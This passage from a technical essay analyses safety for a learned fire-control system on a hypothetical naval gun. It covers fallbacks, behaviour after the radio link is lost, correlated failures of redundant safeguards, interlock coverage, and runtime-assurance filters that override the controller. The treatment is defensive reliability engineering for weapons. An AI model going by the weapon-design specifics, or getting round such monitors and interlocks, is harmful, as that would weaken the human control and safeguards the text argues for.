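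The system should move down the list automatically, because there may be no time to ask an operator, but only a person should be able to move it back up. A controller that could restore itself might switch in and out several times during an attack. The guide says that the human operator should always be able to revoke autonomy, and describes *flexible autonomy*, in which people can switch autonomous functions on and off after deployment without reprogramming. But it allows tighter control over switching risk-reducing functions on or off. The interlock is one of these functions, so the switch that turns off learned aiming should not also turn off the no-fire zone.

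At Lohatla, switching to manual mode removed the computed firing boundaries. If the no-fire zone for the ship's gun ran on the learned controller's computer, the gun would likewise lose that zone just as it switched to a less familiar way of aiming.

A fallback must not depend on the part that failed. If the radar breaks, hand-written aiming code won't work either, so the gun should go directly to human-directed fire instead of trying each fallback in turn. If the mount's train sensor and its spare both break, an electronic interlock has no way to determine where the barrel is pointing, and switching to another aiming method doesn't fix that. The gun then has to stop firing, unless a mechanical cam geared to the mount still works and can by itself prevent the gun from hitting the ship.

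Each switch to a fallback also takes time. A missile at 300 m/s crosses the last 1.5 km, roughly the effective range of a Phalanx, in five seconds. Taking two seconds to switch to hand-written aiming code leaves three seconds to fire, but a gunner who needs six seconds to find the missile would be too late. Human-directed fire is more useful against slower threats, such as small boats and some drones.

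### Backups and off switches in aircraft

Aircraft designers face a similar problem, because an aircraft cannot simply stop in the air. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) analyse several ways to arrange a learned function and its safeguards, but do not test them on a particular aircraft.

One arrangement adds a monitor that disconnects the learned function or marks its output as invalid. Either action effectively switches the function off, which makes sense only if losing it matters less than getting a wrong output from it. That is true of a gun in an exercise but not of one under attack.

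Another adds a backup that takes over. The backup might match the original or offer only a "limp home" capability, like the gun's written aiming. In this arrangement the main function has to recognise its own failure and suspend itself. Fenn and colleagues know of limited evidence that learned functions can do that. Engineers can usually notice a missing output more easily than a wrong one, and a learned controller may go on producing aim orders that look normal after it has mistaken the target. They therefore consider a combined design, in which a separate monitor decides when to switch to the backup. (Runtime assurance develops this idea.)

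Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, the most demanding, to level E. With conventional software, designers may put the main function at level A and a sufficiently independent backup at level C. If the main function is learned, Fenn and colleagues suggest the reverse, with the backup at level A and the learned function at level C, because engineers have no broadly accepted way to determine how often a learned function fails. On the ship, the backup is the simplest aiming program, and it would need the most careful checking.

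Even the reversed design may not be achievable. If the monitor and backup are at level A, current aviation processes still require the learned function to meet level C and the monitor to detect all of the learned function's failures in all operating conditions. Fenn and colleagues think it is unclear whether anyone can satisfy either requirement. They are more hopeful about preventing a failure of the learned function from disabling the monitor, which designers may be able to do by partitioning the two.

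An off switch needs less assurance than a backup because it does a simpler job. A technician can check the switch by confirming that it opens the circuit on every signal that should open it. The backup, a hand-written aiming program, has to track a missile, predict its path and point the barrel in time. If the program is wrong, the gun may miss the missile or fire in a dangerous direction, whereas a switch that opens by mistake only stops the gun.

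A backup can also break without anyone noticing, because it may sit unused for months. If it fails at a constant rate $\lambda$ and the crew tests it every $T$ hours, then for small values of $\lambda T$ the chance that it is already broken when needed is roughly

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

If a defensive gun fails once per 1,000 hours on average and only testing reveals the failure, the chance that it is broken when needed is about 10% if the crew tests it every 200 hours and 1% if they test it every 20. An unused off switch also needs testing, but that takes less time than checking that the gun can still hit a target.

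Fenn and colleagues also discuss a proposal for self-driving cars to accept more uncertainty, and so smaller safety margins, when the situation seems less risky. They object that aviation's fail-safe principles call for margins against unforeseen conditions, and that judging the situation correctly may depend on the same perception whose errors the margin is meant to guard against. This is a good reason to keep the gun's clearance around the mast the same in every mode, even if its response to a failure changes with the mode.

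### Stopping or continuing after lost communications

If the gun is on an uncrewed escort boat instead of a crewed ship, the officer authorises fire by radio, which an enemy can jam. The designer has to decide beforehand whether the gun stops or continues within preset limits when the radio is jammed.

US guidance leans towards stopping when communications fail but allows some operation to continue. The guide says that an unmanned system should enter a safe state if it unexpectedly loses communications for a set time, and that it should distinguish this from a planned radio silence. Under the guide's precept against selecting new targets after communications trouble, earlier human approvals remain in force but should expire after a time that suits the mission. The 2012 edition of the US Department of Defense directive had a similar clause for *semi-autonomous* weapons (those that engage only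 targets an operator has selected) on unmanned platforms.

The 2023 edition has no separate clause on lost communications. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions or, if they can't, to end the engagement or get more input from an operator. A weapon that reaches those limits without a link can't get more input, so it has to end the engagement. The requirement doesn't make it stop before then just because the link has failed.

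The main argument for stopping is that nobody can correct the weapon once the radio link fails. If a fishing boat then enters the area, the officer cannot call off the gun. The directive's definition of an *operator-supervised* weapon also supports stopping, because operators must be able to interrupt such a weapon before it does unacceptable damage. A gun that keeps operating without a link seems not to meet that definition, unless someone nearby can interrupt it another way. The definition matters because supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or uncrewed vessels against objects (not people) can skip the senior review that other autonomous weapons need.

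The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A weapon whose learned controller nobody can interrupt is an obvious candidate for such a ban, although the demand is not specifically about lost communication links.

The main argument for continuing is that an enemy could exploit a stop rule, using a cheap jammer to shut down the gun just before a missile arrives. Some official thinking also favours speed over direct control. US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 says future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. However, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical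 decisions. A September 2026 memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, but the memo concerns approvals and does not change the rules for operating the weapons.

The jamming argument is stronger when more lost links mean an attack. Suppose the radio fails by itself once every 100 hours, and every attack begins with jamming. If attacks also come once every 100 hours, half of all lost links mean an attack. If they come once every 100,000 hours, only about one lost link in 1,000 does. An operator could therefore set the gun to continue after losing the link in a war zone and to stop elsewhere.

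"Continuing within preset limits" is also unclear until someone defines a preset target. An operator cannot have individually selected a missile that is launched after the link fails. The operator could approve any missile in a given sector for the next ten minutes, but the 2023 directive says that a general class of targets is not a "specific target group". If the guide uses the term in the same sense, precept 14 would require the gun to ignore the new missile, which for a purely defensive gun is nearly the same as stopping.

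The case for letting a weapon keep operating after a failure, such as the loss of its operator link, is strongest for a defensive gun that protects people who would otherwise be hit and fires only at fast objects coming towards them over open sea. The case is much weaker for an attack weapon over a city. The drones launched at Zaporizhzhia had no operator link, so a rule requiring one would have prohibited their launch.

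Restoring the link can also be dangerous. A queued order to fire might reach the gun 20 minutes late, when the helicopter is where the missile used to be. The guide advises limiting how long undelivered messages remain valid.

Jamming may also cut off the interlock's own information. If the helicopter reports its position by radio and the interlock blocks all fire without a valid report, jamming stops the gun even if its designers chose to let it keep firing. A less drastic design widens the no-fire zone as the last report gets older. A helicopter that was 2 km away and can fly at 60 m/s may have moved 600 m after ten seconds, which puts it within about 17° of its last bearing. After 20 seconds the angle is about 37°, and after 33 seconds the helicopter could be in any direction, so the gun has to stop. If the crew had orders to fly to an agreed holding area whenever their radio failed, then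 once they had had time to get there, the interlock could block only that sector.

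## Why two safeguards fail together more often than expected

The voting figures for the ship's gun depend on the checks failing independently. But even two devices that share no parts can tend to fail in the same situations, because some situations are hard for almost any design.

Software has a probability of failure because it is uncertain which inputs will arrive, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*. A program that is wrong for one input is wrong every time that input recurs, so its probability of failure is the chance that the next situation is one it gets wrong. That chance depends on where people use the program. A controller can be much less reliable in a busy strait than on the open sea with the same code.

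### Situations that are hard for every design

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) set out the basic theory in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagined a large population of programs that separate teams might write to the same specification. Let $d(x)$ be the fraction of those programs that fail in situation $x$. Later authors call $d(x)$ the *difficulty* of the situation.

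Now pick two programs at random. In any one situation, the choice of the first has no effect on the choice of the second, so both fail with probability $d(x)^2$. Averaging over all the situations $X$ that might arise gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[d(X)^2] = \big(E[d(X)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(d(X))$$

The first term on the right is the product of the two average failure probabilities. The second is the variance of difficulty, which measures how much difficulty differs from one situation to another. A variance can't be negative, so on average two such programs fail together at least as often as the product predicts. The two rates are equal only if every situation is equally hard.

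Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Neither coin affects the other, but both are tossed under the same condition, so the probability that both land tails is $0.5(0.4^2) + 0.5(0.6^2) = 0.26$, not 0.25.

The difference can be much larger for safeguards. Suppose two learned programs on the imaginary ship judge from camera images whether the mast is in the line of fire, and the gun fires only if both judge the line clear. When the mast is in the way, each program wrongly judges the line clear with probability 0.001 in 99% of situations. In the other 1%, perhaps with a low sun directly behind the mast, the probability is 0.5. The average failure probability of each program is

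$$0.99(0.001) + 0.01(0.5) = 0.00599$$

Multiplying the averages gives $0.00599^2 \approx 0.000036$. The true probability that both fail is

$$0.99(0.001^2) + 0.01(0.5^2) \approx 0.0025$$

which is about 70 times higher. If the first program fails, there is an 83% chance that the situation is one of the hard ones, so the second program fails with a probability of about 42% instead of 0.6%.

Improving both programs in the easy situations would hardly reduce joint failures. If each program's failure probability there fell from 0.001 to 0.0001, multiplying the new averages would give 0.000026, but the true probability of joint failure would still be about 0.0025 because almost all joint failures happen in the hard 1% of situations.

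Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how difficulty varies from input to input, so they used distributions they thought plausible. In one, a single program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the assumed variation in difficulty, achieving that rate takes 17 programs. They also showed that if more than half of the possible programs fail in some situation, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong result there more likely.

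These results are averages over programs that teams might have written. A particular pair may fail together less often than the average, and two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together. But an engineer can't infer that a pair is better than average from the fact that separate teams wrote the two programs.

### Designs with different weaknesses

The two teams in that model work separately but in much the same way, so they find the same situations hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, generalised it to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the probability of a joint failure becomes

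$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(d_A, d_B)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the average failure probabilities. The covariance is positive if the situations that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if each method tends to work well where the other is weak.

Suppose the ship's second program uses a laser scanner instead of a camera. Low sun doesn't affect it, but heavy spray does. The camera program has its hard 1% of situations, the scanner program has a different 1%, and the failure probabilities are otherwise the same as before. Each program still fails with probability 0.00599 on average, but the chance that both fail is now

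$$0.98(0.001^2) + 0.02(0.5)(0.001) \approx 0.000011$$

This is less than a third of what multiplication predicts, so different designs can do better than independent ones.

It is hard to prove how often a real pair of safeguards will fail together, because that requires knowing the covariance of their failures. Some shared weaknesses, such as sun and spray, are easy to think of, but the programs may also share one that nobody has thought of, such as a new crane that appears in neither program's training data. Testers could estimate the covariance by counting joint failures, but a good pair fails together too rarely for this to work.

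Testing can also make the programs more alike. Popov and Littlewood's *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the two less diverse. For example, if both of the ship's teams correct their programs using the same recordings, the programs' remaining failures will tend to occur in the same situations, those missing from the recordings.

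### A complex controller and a simple interlock

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid the covariance by considering whether one of the devices has any design faults, rather than how often it fails. The idea grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim plausibly that it has no faults, so its target was only to have no more than one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might argue that it has no design faults at all.

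Littlewood and Rushby call such a device *possibly perfect*, where "perfect" means that it never fails in a way that compromises safety, however long it operates. The interlock on the ship's gun would be perfect if it blocked every shot that would hit the mast. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the learned controller requests such a shot in a randomly chosen situation, and $p_B$ the probability that the interlock is not perfect.

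The argument has three steps. First, the gun can hit the mast only if the controller requests the shot and the interlock is imperfect, because a perfect interlock would block it. Second, assume the worst about an imperfect interlock, that it fails every time the controller does. The probability of an accident is then no more than the probability that the controller fails *and* the interlock is imperfect. Third, whether the interlock is perfect does not vary from one situation to the next. If $p_A$ is known, finding out that the interlock is imperfect gives no information about whether the controller will fail this time. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

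$$P(\text{accident}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

This result holds even though a controller failure probably means the situation is a hard one. A perfect interlock works in hard situations too, and the calculation already assumes that an imperfect one fails.

Suppose engineers estimate a 1% chance that the cam has a design fault. The table compares the cam with the other ways of checking a controller that fails with probability 0.00599.

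| Second device | Probability that a shot at the mast gets through |
|---|---|
| Learned program, if failures were independent | 0.000036 |
| Learned program with the same hard situations | 0.0025 |
| Learned program with different hard situations | 0.000011 |
| Interlock with a 1% chance of being imperfect | At most 0.00006 |

The interlock does about 40 times better than a second learned program with the same weaknesses, even though the interlock's 1% chance of being imperfect looks worse than the program's 0.6% chance of failure. A learned program with different weaknesses does better still, but only if its designers are right about the covariance.

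Calling the second learned program possibly perfect would not help, because developers generally expect a learned program to get some images wrong. According to Littlewood and Rushby, evidence of perfection might include a formal specification that captures the critical properties, a proof that the device meets it, and tests without a failure, since one failure refutes the claim. A mechanical cam might meet that standard.

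The 1% is the chance that an interlock design developed this way has a fault, not the share of hazardous shots that an interlock lets through. Most designs would let none through, but a faulty one might let through every shot it should block. If a navy fits the same design to 50 ships, either all 50 interlocks have the fault or none do.

The bound covers only design faults. Physical failures, such as a worn cam or a short-circuited switch, need a separate calculation, which Littlewood and Rushby leave out for simplicity. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a device that is only "quasi-perfect".

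### Uncertainty about both numbers

In practice nobody knows $p_A$ or $p_B$ exactly, and doubts about one may be connected to doubts about the other. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, assessors see the complex system fail in testing and wonder whether its developers misunderstood the requirements, in which case the simple system may be wrong too.

Suppose the assessors are 90% sure that everyone working on the ship's gun understood what it had to do. If so, $p_A$ is 0.001 and $p_B$ is 0.01. If not, they are 0.01 and 0.5. The average values are 0.0019 and 0.059, and their product is about 0.00011. But the correct bound is the average of the products:

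$$0.9(0.001)(0.01) + 0.1(0.01)(0.5) \approx 0.00051$$

The probability that both safeguards fail together is more than four times higher than expected. The mathematical reason is the same as in the Eckhardt–Lee model, except that possible misunderstandings take the place of hard situations.

Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to put the shared doubts into a separate number, $C$, the probability that some common fault defeats both devices. They assume pessimistically that such a fault makes the system certain to fail. If $C$ captures all the connection between the doubts, then

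$$P(\text{accident}) \le C + (1-C)\,P_A\,P_B$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessors' average estimates, leaving common faults aside. With what they consider plausible values for a well-designed system, $C = 10^{-5}$, $P_A = 10^{-3}$ and $P_B = 10^{-2}$, the bound is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Better devices help only a little from there. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ both fell to $10^{-4}$, their product would be one in 100 million, but the bound would still be about $10^{-5}$ because of $C$.

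These values are judgements rather than measurements. Littlewood and Rushby say they chose a cautious $P_B$ because nobody has experience of assessing probabilities of imperfection. For $C$, they borrowed a limit from UK guidance for civil nuclear systems, which recommends not claiming a probability below $10^{-5}$ for common-cause faults.

They also describe a method by Littlewood and Povyakalo that does not need $C$. The assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If they are 95% confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90% confident that $p_B$ is below $10^{-4}$, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below $10^{-8}$. The remaining doubt of up to 15% is large for a weapon, and the method does not limit how high the failure probability could be if one of the claims is wrong.

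### Wrong specifications and false sensor data

An interlock can do exactly what its specification requires and still make an emergency worse. Littlewood and Rushby describe how this happened with a monitor on an American Airlines Airbus A300 in May 1997. The monitor treated any roll rate above 40° a second as impossible, and so as a sign that a data connection had failed. But the aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays for a while as they tried to recover.

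In February 2005, two engines stopped on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfers between tanks was issuing correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate monitor detected the low fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, and it did not count them as failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers may have added this condition to avoid false alarms. The designers' mistaken idea of a healthy fuel computer had disabled both the pumping and the warning.

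Including such mistakes in $p_B$ doesn't justify multiplying the two failure probabilities. Like the controller, a rule such as "a roll rate above 40° a second means a fault" is right in some situations and wrong in others, and it may fail in the same hard situations as the controller.

False sensor data causes the same difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that checking an action for safety is useless if the check relies on a faulty model of the world. The ship's misaligned radar shifted the reported positions of both the missile and the helicopter by 3°, so the gun would still have fired at the helicopter even if the interlock's program had been perfect.

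For a monitor that watches a controller continuously, Littlewood and Rushby use rates instead of probabilities per situation and give shared equipment its own term:

$$\text{accident rate} \le M + F_A \times P_B$$

Here $M$ is the rate of accidents caused by faults in shared equipment, and $F_A$ is the rate of hazardous requests from all other causes. Suppose the gun's controller makes a hazardous request once every 100 hours, the interlock has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and a radar fault misleads both devices once every 10,000 hours. The bound is then

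$$0.0001 + 0.01(0.001) = 0.00011 \text{ per hour}$$

Proving the interlock's program perfect would reduce this by only 9%. Giving the interlock its own source for the helicopter's position would reduce it by about 90%, if the two sources had nothing in common.

### What a second learned program is still good for

A cam can protect the mast without any perception, but it can't protect a passing fishing boat. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards that engineers can check by conventional methods from guards that themselves depend on AI, usually to perceive their surroundings. An interlock that had to recognise fishing boats would probably depend on AI, in which case the possibly-perfect argument would not apply to it.

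Bloomfield and Rushby still favour diversity in such cases. They think systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than single ones, but that it is hard to show how much diversity helps in any particular case. They call multiplying the failure probabilities "naive". In one of their examples, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian under a self-driving Cruise car, which then dragged the victim several yards. They doubt that any training set would have included such a case, and two programs trained without one might both fail. They add that developers seem to keep finding new rare cases like this as they collect more data.

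Combining diverse sensors can also introduce new faults. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Its radar and laser scanner had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the system kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle, unknown and other, so it never correctly predicted her path.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose using diversity as one layer among several, as in nuclear power stations. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in to keep it within a safe range, and a highly assured shutdown system is the last resort. The limitation system reduces how often the plant needs an expensive emergency shutdown, but it doesn't guarantee safety. On the ship, a second learned program could reject many of the controller's bad requests before they reached the interlock. The safety calculation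 for the mast would still rely only on the interlock. For the fishing boat, the second program might be the only automatic check, and nobody could give a trustworthy figure for its reliability.

### Coverage is a property of the pair

For an interlock that blocks only some hazards, engineers often try to measure coverage and then treat it as a fixed property of the device. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, show why this is wrong. In a given situation, a checker either catches a particular wrong output or misses it. Suppose the gun's controller makes hazardous requests of type $i$ at rate $r_i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the interlock blocks that type and 0 if it doesn't. Then

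$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i r_i c_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

The interlock determines each $c_i$, but the controller and its surroundings determine each $r_i$. Coverage for the same interlock can therefore range from 0, if the controller makes only requests the interlock misses, to 1, if the controller makes only requests the interlock blocks.

Popov and Strigini add that a repair to the controller can make the system worse if it removes a fault the checker always caught but introduces one the checker misses. A repair is sure to help only if it corrects some failures without creating new ones. Retraining a learned controller may create new failures, so it is not sure to help.

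Their analysis also reveals a mistake that testers could easily make. Suppose the gun spends 90% of its time on the open sea, where the controller fails with probability 0.001 and the interlock catches 99% of the failures. It spends the other 10% near harbours, where the controller fails with probability 0.1 and the interlock catches half. Averaging the two coverage figures by time gives 94%. But most of the failures happen near harbours, so the true coverage is

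$$\frac{0.9(0.001)(0.99) + 0.1(0.1)(0.5)}{0.9(0.001) + 0.1(0.1)} \approx 54\%$$

If the controller instead failed mostly on the open sea, averaging by time would underestimate the coverage, so the method can be wrong in either direction.

Another common method is *fault injection*, in which testers deliberately insert faults and count how many the checker catches. Popov and Strigini accept it for some physical faults. For example, exposing a computer to stronger radiation than it will meet in service produces more faults but much the same mix. They see no such reason to trust it for design faults, because invented faults may not resemble real ones. Commanding the gun to 1,000 random angles would be a good way to find a badly cut cam, but it would measure coverage only if the controller's mistakes were also spread at random. Later experiments have measured how a monitor is affected when the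 controller changes.

Coverage does stay fixed for a hazard that the interlock blocks completely. If the cam stops every shot at the mast, it does so for any controller. Retraining then changes $p_A$ but not $p_B$, even if engineers are only 99% sure that the cam stops every such shot.

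## How runtime assurance overrides a learned controller

The cam can stop every shot at the mast because breaking a firing circuit takes effect almost at once, but stopping a barrel takes longer. Suppose the designer of the ship's gun doesn't want the barrel even to point at the mast, and makes the zone that starts at a train angle of 77° a no-point zone. A switch that cut the motor at 77° would act too late, because the barrel would coast into the zone. The safeguard therefore has to predict the barrel's movement and change the controller's command while the barrel still has room to stop.

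### From a proposed command to a safe one

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe runtime assurance as a filter between a controller and the machine it controls. In the gun, the filter would repeat these steps, perhaps 100 times a second:

1. A position sensor on the mount measures the train angle $\theta$, and a computer works out the turn rate $\omega$. Together they make up the *state*, $x$.
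2. The learned controller proposes a command $u_{\text{des}}$ (the desired command), here an acceleration for the train motor.
3. The monitor predicts the angle and turn rate that this command would produce one step later.
4. The monitor checks whether the barrel could still stop short of 77° from there.
5. If it could, the proposed command goes to the motor unchanged. If not, the filter substitutes a safe one. The command that reaches the motor is $u_{\text{act}}$ (the actual command).

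All commands to the motor have to go through the filter. A second line from the controller to the motor would bypass it, as the percussion circuit on older naval guns bypassed the cam.

Step 4 looks ahead because a barrel can be on the right side of the limit and still be certain to cross it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall but can't avoid it. They distinguish the *constraint set*, which contains every state that obeys the rule now, from the *safe set*, which contains only states from which the machine can keep obeying it. A barrel at 76° is in the constraint set at any speed, but it is in the safe set only if it is turning away from the limit or turning slowly enough to stop within one degree.

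### When the monitor must act

Suppose the barrel turns towards the mast at 1 radian (about 57°) per second, and the motor can slow it by 5 radians per second squared. A barrel with turn rate $\omega$ and braking $a$ takes $\omega/a$ seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is $\omega/2$, so it turns through

$$\frac{\omega}{2}\times\frac{\omega}{a} = \frac{\omega^2}{2a} = \frac{1^2}{2\times 5} = 0.1 \text{ radian} \approx 5.7°$$

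The brake does not take hold immediately. If 50 milliseconds pass between the measurement and the braking, the barrel turns another 0.05 radian, or 2.9°. With $\tau$ for the delay and $\theta_L$ for the limit, the barrel can stop in time only if

$$\theta + \omega\tau + \frac{\omega^2}{2a} \le \theta_L$$

At full speed the barrel needs about 8.6° to stop, so the monitor must order full braking by 68.4°. At half that speed it needs only 2.9°, so the monitor can wait until 74.1°. A fixed trigger at 68.4° would also be safe, but it would needlessly stop a slow barrel following a missile at 72°.

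These figures assume a constant speed during the delay, which is reasonable if 1 radian per second is the mount's top speed. If the mount could turn faster, the controller might still be accelerating it during those 50 milliseconds. At 5 radians per second squared, the barrel would reach 1.25 radians per second before braking began and would turn 12.2° in total before stopping. The monitor therefore has to allow for the worst command that could already be on its way to the motor.

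### Switching to a backup

One way to get a safe command is to prepare it beforehand. In the *Simplex* design, a monitor switches between a complicated controller and a simple backup. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the term to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and credit Lui Sha with the summary "simplicity to control complexity". On the gun, the backup $u_b$ could be full braking until the barrel stops. If $x_{\text{next}}$ is the state predicted under the controller's command, the rule is

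$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } x_{\text{next}} \text{ is in the safe set} \\ u_b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The barrel starts in the safe set. At each step, the monitor allows the controller's command only if it keeps the barrel in that set. Otherwise the backup takes over and brakes, and braking from any state in the set keeps the barrel in it. The barrel therefore never leaves the safe set, whatever command the controller sends.

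The monitor can decide whether a state is safe by using a formula worked out beforehand, like the one above, or by simulating the backup while the gun is running to see where the barrel would stop. Hobbs and colleagues consider simulation more practical for complicated machines, for which nobody can find a good formula, but the forecast becomes less reliable as it gets longer. The gun needs only 0.2 seconds to stop once the brake takes hold, so either method should work. For a boat that takes a minute to stop, the forecast would depend much more on wind and waves.

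Switching can also be rough. Suppose the controller keeps ordering the barrel towards 90°. The backup slows the barrel, the monitor detects that it has room again, and control returns to the controller, which accelerates the barrel towards the mast. As this cycle repeats, the barrel judders near the limit and the motor wears out faster. Designers can avoid this by *latching* the backup, so that it stays in control until a release condition holds, such as the controller ordering a turn away from the mast. But during an attack, a latched backup may delay aiming longer than necessary.

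In their aviation analysis, Fenn and colleagues demanded the most assurance of the backup. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the backup needs no such assurance. It only proposes ways to stop, and a checked monitor simulates each one before accepting it. If the latest proposal fails the check, the machine follows the last one that passed. The monitor and its simulation must then be assured instead of the backup, which helps if a safe stop is hard to plan but easy to check. The gun would gain little from this design because its backup is a single braking command.

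### Making the smallest safe change

A filter can also alter the controller's command just enough to make it safe. It needs a measure of how much room is left, which engineers call a *barrier function*, $h(x)$. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. While the barrel is turning towards the mast, and leaving out the delay for now, the gun's barrier function can be

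$$h(x) = \theta_L - \theta - \frac{\omega^2}{2a}$$

This is the angle that would remain between the barrel and the limit if the motor braked fully from now on. (When the barrel is still or turning away, the last term drops out.)

For a machine whose state changes according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, the filter requires

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

Here $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which the state changes, $u$ is the command, $f(x)$ is how the state would change with no command, and $g(x)$ is how strongly the command affects that change. The gradient $\nabla h(x)$ measures how $h$ responds to a small change in each part of the state, so the first term is the rate at which the spare room changes. The function $\alpha$ increases with $h$ and is zero when $h$ is zero. The condition therefore lets the room shrink quickly when there is plenty, but not at all when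 none is left.

Many commands may satisfy the condition, and the filter chooses the one closest to the controller's:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \underset{u \in U}{\arg\min}\; \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition}$$

where $U$ is the set of commands that the motor can carry out, $\lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert$ is the distance between the two commands, and "arg min" means the value of $u$ that makes the squared distance smallest.

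The gun's version is simple enough to solve by hand. Its state changes as $\dot\theta = \omega$ and $\dot\omega = u$. With $\alpha(h) = kh$, where $k$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses, the condition becomes

$$-\omega - \frac{\omega u}{a} + kh \ge 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u \le a\left(\frac{kh}{\omega} - 1\right)$$

The filter passes any controller command below this ceiling and replaces any other command with the ceiling. With $k = 10$ per second and a barrel turning at 0.5 radians per second, the ceilings are as follows.

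| Spare room $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed (rad/s²) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7° | 5 | Any command passes |
| 2.9° | 0 | The barrel may coast but not speed up |
| 1.4° | −2.5 | At least half braking |
| 0° | −5 | Full braking |

If the controller commands an acceleration of 3 with 1.4° to spare, the filter replaces it with −2.5. If the controller commands −4, the filter passes the command unchanged. A Simplex monitor would allow the acceleration of 3 until almost no room was left, then brake fully.

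Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on a vehicle that accelerates towards an obstacle. The filter intervened more gradually but stayed slightly further from the obstacle. A larger $k$ reduces that extra distance. With $k = 40$, the gun's filter would start to intervene at 1.4° of spare room instead of 5.7°, but it would have to brake more abruptly. That may be the better choice for a gun that has to follow missiles close to the mast, because lost shooting time matters more there than motor wear.

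### Why the barrel stays inside the limit

The guarantee follows from the barrier condition in three steps. First, there is always a command that satisfies it. Full braking ($u = -a$) makes the first two terms cancel, and what is left, $kh$, is never negative inside the safe set. Second, any command that satisfies the condition keeps $h$ from falling faster than the rate $kh$. Third, a quantity that falls no faster than in proportion to its own size can get close to zero but never reach it:

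$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-kt} > 0$$

A barrel that starts with room to spare therefore always has some left, and since the braking distance is never negative, the barrel never crosses 77°.

These steps don't use the controller's command $u_{\text{des}}$, which affects which safe command the filter picks but not whether that command is safe. The result would hold even if the controller were badly trained or sent random numbers. Hobbs and colleagues point out that developers can retrain the controller without redoing the proof.

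The guarantee covers only the hazards that $h$ describes. If $h$ describes only the mast, the filter will pass a command that points the gun at the helicopter. The designer can add a barrier function for each hazard, but then a command has to satisfy all of them, and sometimes none can. If the helicopter flies close to the mast, for instance, the barrel may be unable to stop short of one zone without stopping inside the other. The motion filter then has no safe command to pass, but an interlock in the firing circuit can still withhold the voltage.

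### Errors in braking and bearing

The proof assumes equations that a real mount does not follow exactly. Suppose the ship rolls and the motor can brake the barrel at only 4 radians per second squared instead of 5. The monitor still orders full braking at 68.4°, and the barrel is at 71.3° when the brake takes hold. The barrel now needs 7.2° to stop instead of 5.7°, so it stops at 78.4°, which is 1.4° past the limit. Although the braking is only 20% too weak, the barrel crosses 77°, where it should have stopped, at 0.45 radian per second, or 45% of its original speed.

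An error in the measured bearing shifts the barrel's stopping point by the same amount. If the position sensor reads 2° low, the monitor acts 2° late and the barrel stops at 79°. With both errors it stops at 80.4°. The barrel still misses the mast, which begins at 85°, but the errors use up some of the clearance meant for rounds that leave the gun late.

The designer can restore the guarantee by planning for the worst values. With $a_{\min}$ for the weakest braking and $\varepsilon$ for the largest bearing error, the condition becomes

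$$\theta + \varepsilon + \omega\tau + \frac{\omega^2}{2a_{\min}} \le \theta_L$$

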